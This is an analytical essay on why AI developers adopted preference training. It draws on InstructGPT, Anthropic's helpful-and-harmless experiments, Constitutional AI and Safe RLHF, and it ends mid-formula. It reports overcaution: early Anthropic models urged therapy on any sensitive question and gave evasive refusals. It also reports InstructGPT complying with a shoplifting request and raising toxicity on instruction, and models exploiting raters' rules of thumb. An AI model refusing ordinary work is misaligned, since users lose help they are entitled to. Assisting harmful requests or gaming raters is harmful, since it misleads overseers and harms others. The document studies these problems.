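# Why AI developers adopted preference training: helpfulness gains or harm reduction

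## Preference training and the rival explanations for its spread

Preference training is a stage in building an AI language model. People compare the model's answers and mark the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model to write more answers like those people preferred. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In later variants, another AI model does some or all of the judging. The method came out of research on AI safety. In January 2022, before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI made a model trained this way the default in its commercial text service. Preference training has since become a standard step in building AI assistants.

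Preference training may have spread because it made models more useful, so that any developer who wanted customers needed it, or because it made models less harmful. If developers adopted it to reduce harm, there is some reason to expect them to adopt other safety techniques. If they adopted it because users liked the product better, its spread gives little reason to expect them to adopt safeguards that users won't notice.

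### How the training works

Preference training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given a question, a base model may continue with more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

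In the first step, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts. The contractors made up some of the prompts themselves, and customers had typed others into OpenAI's test interface. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, on about 13,000 prompts. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it involves no comparisons. A developer could stop here and have a model that follows instructions to some extent.

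The second step uses comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Earlier work gave a reason to rank answers rather than mark each out of ten. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They found comparisons easier to give than scores in some of these settings, and just as useful for learning what people wanted.

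The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer. It outputs a single number that predicts how much people would like that answer compared with others.

In the third step the language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. No person reads these answers. That is the economy of the method: a limited stock of human judgements can steer a very large number of training examples. The quantity that the algorithm maximises is the score minus a penalty:

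reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives that answer, π_start(y|x) is the probability it gave before this step began, and β sets how strict the penalty is. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, its penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3β. The logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π_start(y|x), averaged over the model's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

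The penalty is there because the reward model only roughly approximates the raters' judgments. A language model trained hard enough to get high scores can produce answers that the reward model rates highly but people would not. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) had already used such a penalty.

Developers do preference training in different ways. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the version built at Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff. The researchers skipped written demonstrations and set the penalty so low that they thought it might be unnecessary. In the last phase of the project, they collected fresh comparisons on the newest models and retrained roughly every week.

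### From scores to win rates and Elo points

The reward model's scores have an exact meaning. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

This formula is the Bradley–Terry model from statistics, which dates from 1952. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The probability depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 1.5 is neither good nor bad on its own.

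Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. Raters should prefer A in about 73 comparisons out of 100. If one model's answer scored 1 point higher than another's in every comparison, its win rate (the share of comparisons in which raters prefer its answer) would be about 73%.

Some papers instead report Elo points, the scale used in chess. A player rated Δ points above an opponent has an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). This is the same curve in other units. One unit of reward-model score equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, which is the conversion Bai and colleagues use, so model A in the example leads by 174 points. A lead of zero means a win rate of 50%, so a model that raters preferred "55% of the time" has only a small lead.

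These figures don't show why the raters chose as they did. An answer can win because it solved the problem or because the other answer contained a slur, and the reward model converts both preferences into the same kind of score.

### The technique and the data inside it

Preference training works the same way whatever the reason for a rater's choice, so a developer decides what it teaches by deciding what to ask the raters. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers brought the model ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* answer, which the reward model was then trained to score lower. The first batch of data held about 44,000 helpfulness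 comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The same procedure produces a helpful-only model if the harmlessness comparisons are left out.

InstructGPT, OpenAI's first preference-trained product, was trained mainly for helpfulness. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They let the model comply with harmful requests and left refusals for later work. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, they said, this was what they really cared about. Bai and colleagues describe InstructGPT as a model without harmlessness training. This is accurate about refusals but slightly overstated, since the raters did take toxic and biased language into account.

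"Developers adopted preference training" covers two decisions, to train on preference comparisons and to include comparisons about harmlessness. A company could start training on comparisons to serve its customers, then add harmlessness comparisons a year later for some other reason, or it could never add them.

### Why invent it, why ship it, why copy it

The people who devised preference training, the company that first sold it, and the companies that followed may each have had different motives.

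Christiano and colleagues gave two motives for inventing preference training. First, many tasks have goals that a person can recognise but cannot write as a formula or demonstrate, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped simulated robot. Second, a formula that only roughly captures the goal tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person, a problem they connected to wider worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours. Both motives concern getting a machine to do what someone wants, and neither involves preventing abusive or dangerous answers, the target of later harmlessness training. The method's origin in safety research therefore does not show that the people who first built it mainly wanted harmless chatbots.

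The opening sentence of OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (27 January 2022), presents the new models as much better at following users' intentions, and also as more truthful and less toxic. The trade press emphasized truthfulness and lower toxicity. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) gave complaints about toxic language and misinformation as the reason for the change, and VentureBeat's headline was *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*. However, a list of benefits does not show which one led OpenAI to release the models, and a company has reason to advertise all of them.

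Companies that came later had seen ChatGPT succeed from the end of 2022, evidence that OpenAI didn't have in January of that year. People disagreed almost at once about how much of that success came from preference training. In the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), one person credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and ChatGPT with starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Another attributed the excitement to a free and convenient chat window. Christiano, who was first author on the 2017 paper, guessed that imitating good example dialogues would have had much the same effect. He also doubted that RLHF would have gone undeveloped without the safety researchers, and thought that if developers passed it over, the most likely cause would be some cruder technique that worked as well. If the chat window accounted for most of ChatGPT's success, other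 companies may have copied preference training mainly because it was part of a product they admired.

### Four explanations and two tests

That leaves four explanations. The first is helpfulness gains, since preference training made models do what users asked. The second is harm reduction for its own sake, where the developer wants less harm in the world and would give something up to get it. The third is harm reduction as a product benefit. An assistant that insults people damages the company's reputation and may expose it to lawsuits, and a bank or an airline will not put it in front of its own customers. The fourth is imitation of a successful product by companies that may not have known clearly what made it succeed.

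To help separate the two explanations, we can ask whether developers would adopt preference training if it made models more helpful without reducing harm, and whether they would adopt it if it reduced harm without making models more helpful.

| Explanation | If it only helped users | If it only reduced harm | What else one would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness gains | Yes | No | Harmlessness data arrives late, and developers trim it where it annoys users |
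| Harm reduction for its own sake | No | Yes, even at some cost in sales | Effort also goes to harms that no customer sees |
| Harm reduction as a product benefit | No | Yes, where customers, courts or the press would notice | Effort follows exposure: most for consumer brands and business clients, least for hidden harms |
| Imitation | Yes, if the admired product had it | Yes, if the admired product had it | Adoption bunches after a hit, and companies copy the whole package without testing the parts |

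Each row shows what would happen if that motive were the only one. Real companies have several motives, so both answers can be yes. Either benefit would then have been enough by itself, and the question of which was the "real" reason loses some of its meaning. Both answers can also be no, if the method was worth adopting only because it offered the two benefits together.

The two harm explanations have the same results on both tests, and only who notices the harm can distinguish them. A company that trains its model not to use slurs may be doing so for either reason, but commercial motives explain less well why a company would spend money on a danger its customers have never heard of. Imitation can explain how the practice spread through the industry, but not how it began, because something made the first product worth copying, presumably its usefulness, its good behavior, or both.

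The second test is harder to interpret because preference training takes relatively few resources. OpenAI said its whole procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data needed to train the base model. A fairly mild concern about harm might therefore be enough for a developer to adopt it, so a positive result would be weak evidence of how much a developer would give up for safety. A loss of ability, often called an alignment tax, is a more serious drawback. In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that methods that make models worse at tasks people care about are less likely to be adopted. That prediction does not settle whether developers would adopt a method that only reduces harm, with no loss of ability.

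### Benefits that are hard to classify

All of this assumes that gains in helpfulness can be distinguished from reductions in harm. Often they can, since a better-organised summary is more helpful and a refusal to plan a robbery reduces harm. But some of the improvements that developers cared about most did both.

Truthfulness is the largest category that can count as either helpfulness or harm reduction. Ouyang and colleagues treated it as a separate criterion from both. Bai and colleagues included honesty in helpfulness and told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful. OpenAI's announcement reported fewer falsehoods and invented facts among its measures of safety. The way truthfulness is classified can therefore change which explanation the same results appear to support.

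OpenAI's raters also gave each answer a yes-or-no label, "inappropriate for customer assistant". They had earlier marked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped that label because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. A toxic paragraph, for example, is harmful coming from a chatbot but may be useful to someone training a filter for toxic text. The replacement was one of several stand-ins for harm, but it applies a commercial standard, whether the answer would be acceptable from a company's assistant. The written guidance for borderline cases in the final evaluation similarly asked raters which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. An improvement on this label fits harm reduction as a product benefit very well, and it fits the helpfulness explanation nearly as well, since a customer who gets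 an inappropriate reply has also not been helped.

Even the plain definition of harmlessness depends partly on what the user wanted. Raters were to mark down sexual or violent content that nobody had asked for, and producing such content is partly a failure to follow the request. Bad medical advice is also both harmful and unhelpful.

One workable rule is to classify an improvement by whom the bad answer would hurt. If it would hurt the person who asked, and that person would notice, the improvement is a helpfulness gain, whatever heading the developer reported it under. If it would hurt other people, or if the user wanted the harmful answer and did not get it, the improvement is harm reduction. By this rule, an invented fact in a summary is mostly a helpfulness problem, and convincing disinformation written on request is a harm problem. The customer-assistant label stays ambiguous, because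 a rater's yes does not show whether the answer was rude to the user, offensive about someone else, or just embarrassing for the company.

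## What raters preferred in the InstructGPT experiments

OpenAI's InstructGPT study measured both helpfulness and harm reduction on the same models. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters which answers they preferred on prompts from OpenAI's customers, and also measured toxicity, bias and truthfulness. Raters strongly preferred the preference-trained model. Most of the reductions in harm were small, or appeared only when the prompt asked for them.

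### How the experiment worked

The contractors who produced the training data also served as the main raters. Applicants took a screening test in which they flagged offensive or upsetting text, ranked answers by quality and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers hired those whose judgments matched their own and who handled the delicate prompts well. These raters were therefore probably quicker than an average customer to notice harmful text, so any reduction in harm had a good chance of affecting their choices.

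The test set held about 3,200 prompts, fewer than two per customer on average, from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Contractors sorted a larger set of customer prompts by type. About 46% were requests for the model to write something, such as an advertisement or a story, 12% were open questions, and 11% were requests for ideas.

The researchers trained models of three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They compared four main versions:

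- GPT-3 on its own
- GPT-3 with a "few-shot" prompt, a passage of examples in front of the user's request that gets the model to treat the request as an instruction
- GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' demonstrations
- InstructGPT, which adds the reward model and reinforcement learning

The team made a serious effort to find a good few-shot prompt for GPT-3. Two researchers each spent an hour looking, and the team kept the prompt with the highest reward-model score. During reinforcement learning, InstructGPT also trained on some of GPT-3's original training text to limit losses on academic benchmarks, but this had little effect on raters' preferences.

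### The win rates

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of direct comparisons, and to that GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt in 71 ± 4% (95% confidence intervals). They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A company could therefore please its customers more with a smaller model, which would be much cheaper to run.

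On the Elo scale, an 85% preference rate is a lead of about 300 points and 71% is about 155, so a well-chosen prompt closed nearly half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. This fits OpenAI's account that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. Much of the benefit to customers was not having to spend an hour finding the right prompt.

The comparison could have been unfair to GPT-3. The test prompts came from users of an earlier InstructGPT, so they tended to be direct instructions, which GPT-3 handles badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. These are often openings for the model to continue, such as the first two entries in a list of baby names. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

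The raters had supplied the training data, so they might also have been rewarding their own tastes. To check this, the researchers hired a separate group who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which also suggests that the preference did not depend on choosing raters who were alert to harm.

Other labels give some idea of what the raters liked. InstructGPT attempted the right task and obeyed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3. About 26% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained a constraint of this kind, so customers would often have noticed the difference.

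The gain depended on the kind of instruction training. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. The researchers thought this was partly because academic collections are weighted towards tasks a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two uses made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

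### Toxicity, bias and harmful requests

To measure toxicity, the researchers used RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of sentence openings, some of them rude or violent, which a model has to continue. They drew 5,000 openings, including more of the toxic ones than a random sample would contain, and scored the continuations with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. For the largest models, the average scores were as follows (lower is less toxic):

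| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

When the models were told to be respectful, InstructGPT's average toxicity score was 16% lower than GPT-3's, a result Ouyang and colleagues summarise as about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When the models were told to be offensive, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3. At 6 billion parameters it scored 0.512, nearly double GPT-3's 0.261.

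InstructGPT's improvement at doing what the prompt asked explains all three rows. That makes the 25% reduction look more like a helpfulness gain than a reduction in harm, because someone who asks for polite text and gets it has been helped. Such requests were also rare, since only 0.4% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained an explicit safety constraint. But those prompts came mostly from a test interface, and a company building a product could ask for respectful output in every request it sent.

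Human raters scored continuations of 1,729 of the openings. With and without the respectful instruction, they judged the model with only supervised fine-tuning to be the least toxic but ranked it last, even though they had been told to rank less toxic text higher whenever all the continuations were plausible. This was probably because the model's continuations often weren't plausible. It scored lowest for continuing the sentence naturally, and the researchers suspected that it wrote very short or broken text. Very short text has little room for insults, so low toxicity alone was not enough to make raters like a model. This isn't a clean test of whether people prefer helpful answers to harmless ones, since the raters may just have been rejecting bad writing.

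InstructGPT showed no improvement on bias. The researchers gave the models pairs of sentences that differed in one social detail, such as whether a mechanic who had finished a repair was "he" or "she". If p is the share of the probability that a model gives to one sentence of the pair, its entropy in bits is

H = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A model with no preference between the two sentences in a pair gives each a probability of 0.5, which is an entropy of 1. A model that gives one of them a probability of 92% has an entropy of about 0.4. On CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 pairs, the largest GPT-3 averaged 0.410 and InstructGPT 0.413. On Winogender, a set of 120 pairs about gender and occupations, the figures were 0.735 and 0.737. The respectful instruction lowered InstructGPT's entropy on both sets, which this measure counts as more bias. But the researchers caution that the tuned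 models may have become more certain of their choices whether or not a stereotype was involved.

InstructGPT also complied with harmful requests. In one published example, the prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. InstructGPT wrote a full paragraph of shoplifting advice, while GPT-3 continued with more questions, including how to get away with murder. GPT-3's output was safer only because the model failed to treat the prompt as a question to answer. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the problem, but they did not select among the outputs.

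OpenAI checked answers to ordinary customer prompts for sexual content, violent content, abuse of protected groups and encouragement of abuse. Rates were low for both GPT-3 and InstructGPT, with no significant improvement in any category. Only one proxy for harm clearly improved, an ambiguous label for whether an answer was appropriate for a customer assistant.

### Which stage of training produced which gain

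Supervised fine-tuning involves no comparisons, so any gain it produced is not evidence for preference training in the strict sense. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size 73.4 ± 2% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula can turn win rates into quantities that add up. If W is the win rate, the lead in reward-score units is

lead = ln( W / (1 − W) )

InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 is then ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73, and its lead over the supervised model is ln(0.734/0.266), or about 1.01. This would mean the comparison stages accounted for about 58% of the total gain and the demonstrations for the rest. Given the margins of error, the comparison stages' share could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

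This split is rough because it assumes that leads add up exactly. The same arithmetic puts GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt slightly ahead of the supervised model, but Ouyang and colleagues found the supervised model ahead. The data also differed between stages, with customers writing only about 11% of the prompts used for supervised fine-tuning but about 80% of those used for the reward model. Part of the apparent benefit of comparisons may therefore come from seeing many more real requests. However, the researchers used the reward model to choose the best supervised model, so the supervised baseline had already gained a little from the comparisons. A fair estimate is that the comparison stages produced about half of the gain, or somewhat more.

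The harm and truthfulness results divide differently. OpenAI's announcement gives these figures for each stage:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts when working from a given text (lower is better) | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| Toxicity score with the respectful instruction (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
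| Suitable for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81% | 88% | 90% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the fall in toxicity and about three-quarters of the improvement in suitability. It also produced the largest fall in invented facts, though the rate rose again somewhat in InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues report 21% for InstructGPT rather than 17%, which is still about half of GPT-3's rate. By contrast, all of the gain on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, came after the supervised stage. The score roughly doubled, but the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than the GPT-3 of its size.

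Raters liked the model considerably more after the step that defines preference training, but its toxicity barely changed. At least on these measurements, a developer who wanted only less toxic text could have stopped after training on demonstrations.

OpenAI also had an earlier method aimed directly at harm. Its researchers wrote a small set of example answers on sensitive subjects, chosen to reflect particular values, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them without using any comparisons between answers. Raters then scored 120 answers from each size of model. OpenAI reported that the models fine-tuned this way followed the intended behaviour most closely, with a larger effect in larger models. The researchers were surprised that so little data worked so well. The tests used 40 chosen prompts and a different scoring scale, so the results can't be compared directly with InstructGPT's. They do show that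 developers could change how a model handled sensitive subjects without training on comparisons.

### Why the raters' instructions matter

The raters put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, but not in the final evaluation. The training labels taught the reward model to give high scores to answers that helped with harmful requests, which led to the shoplifting advice.

Ouyang and colleagues were looking into refusals as a way to put harmlessness first in training. They worried that a model might also learn to refuse innocent requests, which they thought would be undesirable for most applications. They also thought customers would probably need to be able to adjust what the model refused, because different applications carry different risks.

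InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons under instructions that probably gave harm more weight than most customers would. In most cases, raters were to rank a more truthful and harmless answer above a more helpful one. A much more helpful answer could still win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one, such as medical or legal advice. If raters had been told to ignore harm, a high win rate for a helpful model would be weak evidence of which benefit people valued more.

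The same rules could have lowered InstructGPT's win rate on prompts where it complied with a harmful request and GPT-3 wrote something irrelevant. The researchers do not report the same comparison under both sets of instructions, so the size of either effect is unknown. The effect on the overall win rate depends on how many prompts raised a question of harm.

### How much of the win rate could harm reduction explain?

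It is possible to put a limit on this. Suppose that harm reduction was the only benefit, so that the two models tied on every ordinary prompt, with each winning half the time. Suppose also that InstructGPT won every prompt where harm was at stake. If h is the share of prompts where harm was at stake, the overall win rate is

W = h · 1 + (1 − h) · ½

which rearranges to h = 2W − 1. To reach 85%, harm would have to be at stake in 70% of prompts. To reach the 71% win rate against GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, it would have to be at stake in 42%.

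Few customer prompts contained sensitive content. Contractors marked 6.9% of the prompts used to train the reward model as sensitive, and 5.3% of those in the validation set. If harm was at stake in 6.9% of test prompts, and InstructGPT won all of those and tied on the rest, its win rate would have been about 53.5%.

The assumption about ties is artificial, but the limit can do without it. Give InstructGPT a win on every harm-related prompt, remove those prompts, and ask what win rate it must have had on the rest. The answer is

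(W − h) / (1 − h)

With W at 85% and h at 6.9%, this comes to about 84%, so removing every sensitive prompt would have lowered the win rate by about one point at most.

A model can produce harmful text from an innocent prompt, so counting sensitive prompts may miss some of the harm. The customer-assistant label helps because it describes the answers. About 19% of GPT-3's answers were unsuitable for a customer assistant, a figure that overstates the share of harmful answers because it includes some that were merely unhelpful or embarrassing. Even if InstructGPT won every one of those comparisons because GPT-3's answer was harmful, it must still have won about 81% of the others.

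Invented facts could also count as harms if truthfulness is treated as a safety matter. About 12% of test prompts asked the model to work from a given text, and GPT-3 invented something in 41% of those answers, or about 5% of all prompts. Adding these to the unsuitable answers, assuming no overlap, gives about 24% of prompts. InstructGPT's win rate on the remaining 76% must still have been about 80%.

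These limits are approximate. The rates for unsuitable answers and invented facts are averages over all three model sizes, while the 85% is for the largest model alone. The count of invented facts leaves out false statements in answers to open questions. Raters may also have reacted to slight rudeness that they would not have labelled as unsuitable. But the resulting errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion that most of the raters' preference for InstructGPT came from something other than reduced harm.

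A better objection is that a win rate counts every prompt equally. Suppose one answer in 10,000 encourages a suicidal user to go ahead. Removing that answer would not visibly change the win rate, but a developer might care about it more than about thousands of better-written advertisements. The calculation therefore puts an upper limit on how much harm reduction contributed to the raters' choices, but not on how much it mattered to OpenAI. If OpenAI did adopt the method to prevent rare and serious harms, though, these experiments gave it little evidence that the method worked. The worst content was too rare to show a difference, and InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to follow a harmful instruction.

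The low share of sensitive prompts is also specific to OpenAI's customers at the time. For most of the project, OpenAI chose them from a waiting list that had begun with its employees' contacts. It also reviewed applications before they went live, filtered content and watched for misuse. A free public chatbot such as ChatGPT would probably attract more harmful requests, so harm could make up a larger share in the same calculation.

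### What a rater's preference leaves open

The raters were contractors rather than customers. They didn't know what the person who wrote a prompt would do with the answer, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater could misjudge what the user wanted. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor judge most comparisons. When several contractors judged the same comparisons, they agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

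Raters can also like the wrong things. When OpenAI had earlier used preference training on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, it found that raters of summaries relied on simple rules of thumb, which its models were probably exploiting. The raters even preferred a copy of the article's first three sentences to the trained models' summaries. InstructGPT had a similar fault. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. Some of the 85% may therefore reflect habits that pleased raters but would have annoyed customers, though probably not most of it, given how often GPT-3 failed to attempt the task at all.

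OpenAI also noted that the models it deployed to customers learned from the same human feedback as those in the experiment, but by a slightly different training method. Scale, which supplied some of OpenAI's raters, reported in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* that one model in the commercial series, davinci-002, had no reinforcement learning stage. OpenAI made it by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on the model's own highly scored answers. Its successor, davinci-003, was trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Customers could therefore get some of the benefit of human judgments without the full procedure, but the win rates for InstructGPT don't show how much.

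Even with these reservations, the study is good evidence that preference training improved the product, and that OpenAI knew this when it announced the new default models. The improvement could have been a reason to adopt the method, but the study does not establish that it was OpenAI's reason, because the raters would have made the same choices if the company had cared only about toxicity.

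## Experiments that train helpfulness and harmlessness separately

InstructGPT's raters judged each answer as a whole, so the study allows only an estimate of how much harmfulness influenced their choices. In 2022, Anthropic separated the two goals more directly by training some models for helpfulness alone and others for both helpfulness and harmlessness, then testing all of them on both. Other researchers have since tested parts of the result with different data and methods. If helpfulness training always made a model less harmful too, a developer would get both benefits together, and it would be hard to tell which one it wanted.

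### Helpful-only and combined models at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues trained assistants of various sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. They trained some on only the helpfulness comparisons and others on both the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Crowdworkers then chatted with two models at once and chose between their answers at every turn. The researchers converted the win rates into separate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

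Crowdworkers found it far easier to provoke harmful answers from the helpful-only models than from the models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The combined models were still very helpful, but crowdworkers preferred the helpful-only models when judging helpfulness alone. Harmlessness training therefore greatly reduced harm but also made the models less helpful, perhaps enough for users to notice.

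How much harmlessness training reduces helpfulness depends on what people ask. In another test, the researchers hired professional writers to compose examples of good conversations, and crowdworkers compared the writers' answers with the models'. The crowdworkers preferred the combined model's answers to the writers' 56% of the time, but the helpful-only model's only 51% of the time, which reverses the usual order. The researchers thought the writers' prompts differed from those in ordinary conversations and that many were easy. The crowdworkers' judgments were also noisy, agreeing with those of Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time.

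### Reward models that do worse than chance

The conflict between the goals was clearer in the reward models. Bai and colleagues trained a series of them on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of helpfulness comparisons from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They then tested each reward model on new helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

Reward models trained only on helpfulness picked the less harmful answer much less than half the time, which is worse than chance. Those trained only on harmlessness also did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer.

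A reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons learns to give high scores to clear, complete answers, which can lead it to favor harmful ones. If a user asks for help with a bank robbery, for example, it scores a clear plan above a refusal. If the helpfulness and harm labels were exact opposites on every pair of answers, a reward model that was right about helpfulness 70% of the time would be right about harm 30% of the time. Accuracy below 50% therefore means that what the model learned from one dataset was often wrong for the other.

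Training on a mixture of both kinds of data solved much of this problem, especially in larger models. The researchers suggested that a reward model may learn to distinguish ordinary requests from harmful ones and apply a different standard to each. A larger model would be better at telling them apart.

They also varied how much the harmlessness data counted. Training a reward model means reducing its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the raters' choices. The researchers used

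total loss = helpfulness loss + λ · harmlessness loss

and tried values of λ between 1 and 10. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the largest, with 52 billion. Accuracy averaged over both goals was best when λ was 2 or 3, so some extra weight on harmlessness improved the overall result.

This experiment measured how well reward models judge pairs of answers, which is easier than writing a good answer. Bai and colleagues still expected helpfulness and harmlessness to conflict in the assistants themselves, and thought caution would somewhat reduce the assistants' performance.

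### Models that recommended therapy

Early in the project, many of Anthropic's models gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers said this greatly limited the models' usefulness.

The researchers concluded that training had pushed too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. A model can score very well on harmlessness just by recognising harmful requests and replying "I can't answer that" to all of them. Helpfulness is harder because each question needs a different answer. The models' harmlessness scores had risen to the top of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the middle and probably had room to improve.

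The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore make a model more or less cautious by changing the mix of prompts, without changing the training method. Bai and colleagues reported that they could produce models that avoided almost every sensitive subject or models that almost always engaged.

### Did the data create the conflict?

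How Anthropic collected its harmlessness data may have caused part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Each conversation continued from the answer the crowdworker picked as more harmful. This suited Anthropic's research on how models fail, but it made conversations steadily worse. Models could learn from the data which answers to avoid, but after the first turn it contained almost no examples of a good reply to someone with a harmful aim.

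A good reply might explain why the request was harmful and try to talk the person out of it. The researchers called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator". They recommended that others ask crowdworkers to choose the better answer instead. In early trials, however, some crowdworkers had found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful reply, and made mistakes.

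If this was the whole explanation, better data should remove the conflict. Three later projects changed how developers collect or use the data.

In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from an AI model. The researchers acknowledged that their crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and one of their aims was a model that would refuse such requests but explain why.

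The researchers gave a helpful-only model prompts designed to produce harmful answers. In one example, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticise its answer according to a written principle and rewrite it. The new answer said that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They fine-tuned a base model on rewritten answers like this one.

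In the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and an AI model judged which answer better fitted one of only about ten principles. The researchers combined these judgments with human comparisons of helpfulness to train a single reward model.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants less harmful than the earlier ones at the same level of helpfulness. This supports the view that the first dataset made the conflict worse than it had to be. But the researchers had also changed the test by telling crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which lowered the harmlessness scores of models that simply refused. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better definition of harmlessness. The older helpful-only and combined models still showed a trade-off under the new instructions.

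In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge the same pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Workers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the two answers once for each goal.

In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other responds to the question in a fuller, better-organised way. The refusal ranks higher for harmlessness and the fuller answer for helpfulness. Workers label the two goals separately, so they don't have to weigh one against the other, even though the rankings still conflict.

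Dai and colleagues left the weighing to the training process. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. A positive cost means that an answer is probably unsafe. The goal was then to

maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ 0

where J_R is the average reward and J_C is the average cost plus a constant that the researchers choose to make the limit stricter or looser. A standard technique, the Lagrangian method, turns this into a single quantity for the language model to minimise:

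−J_R + λ · J_C

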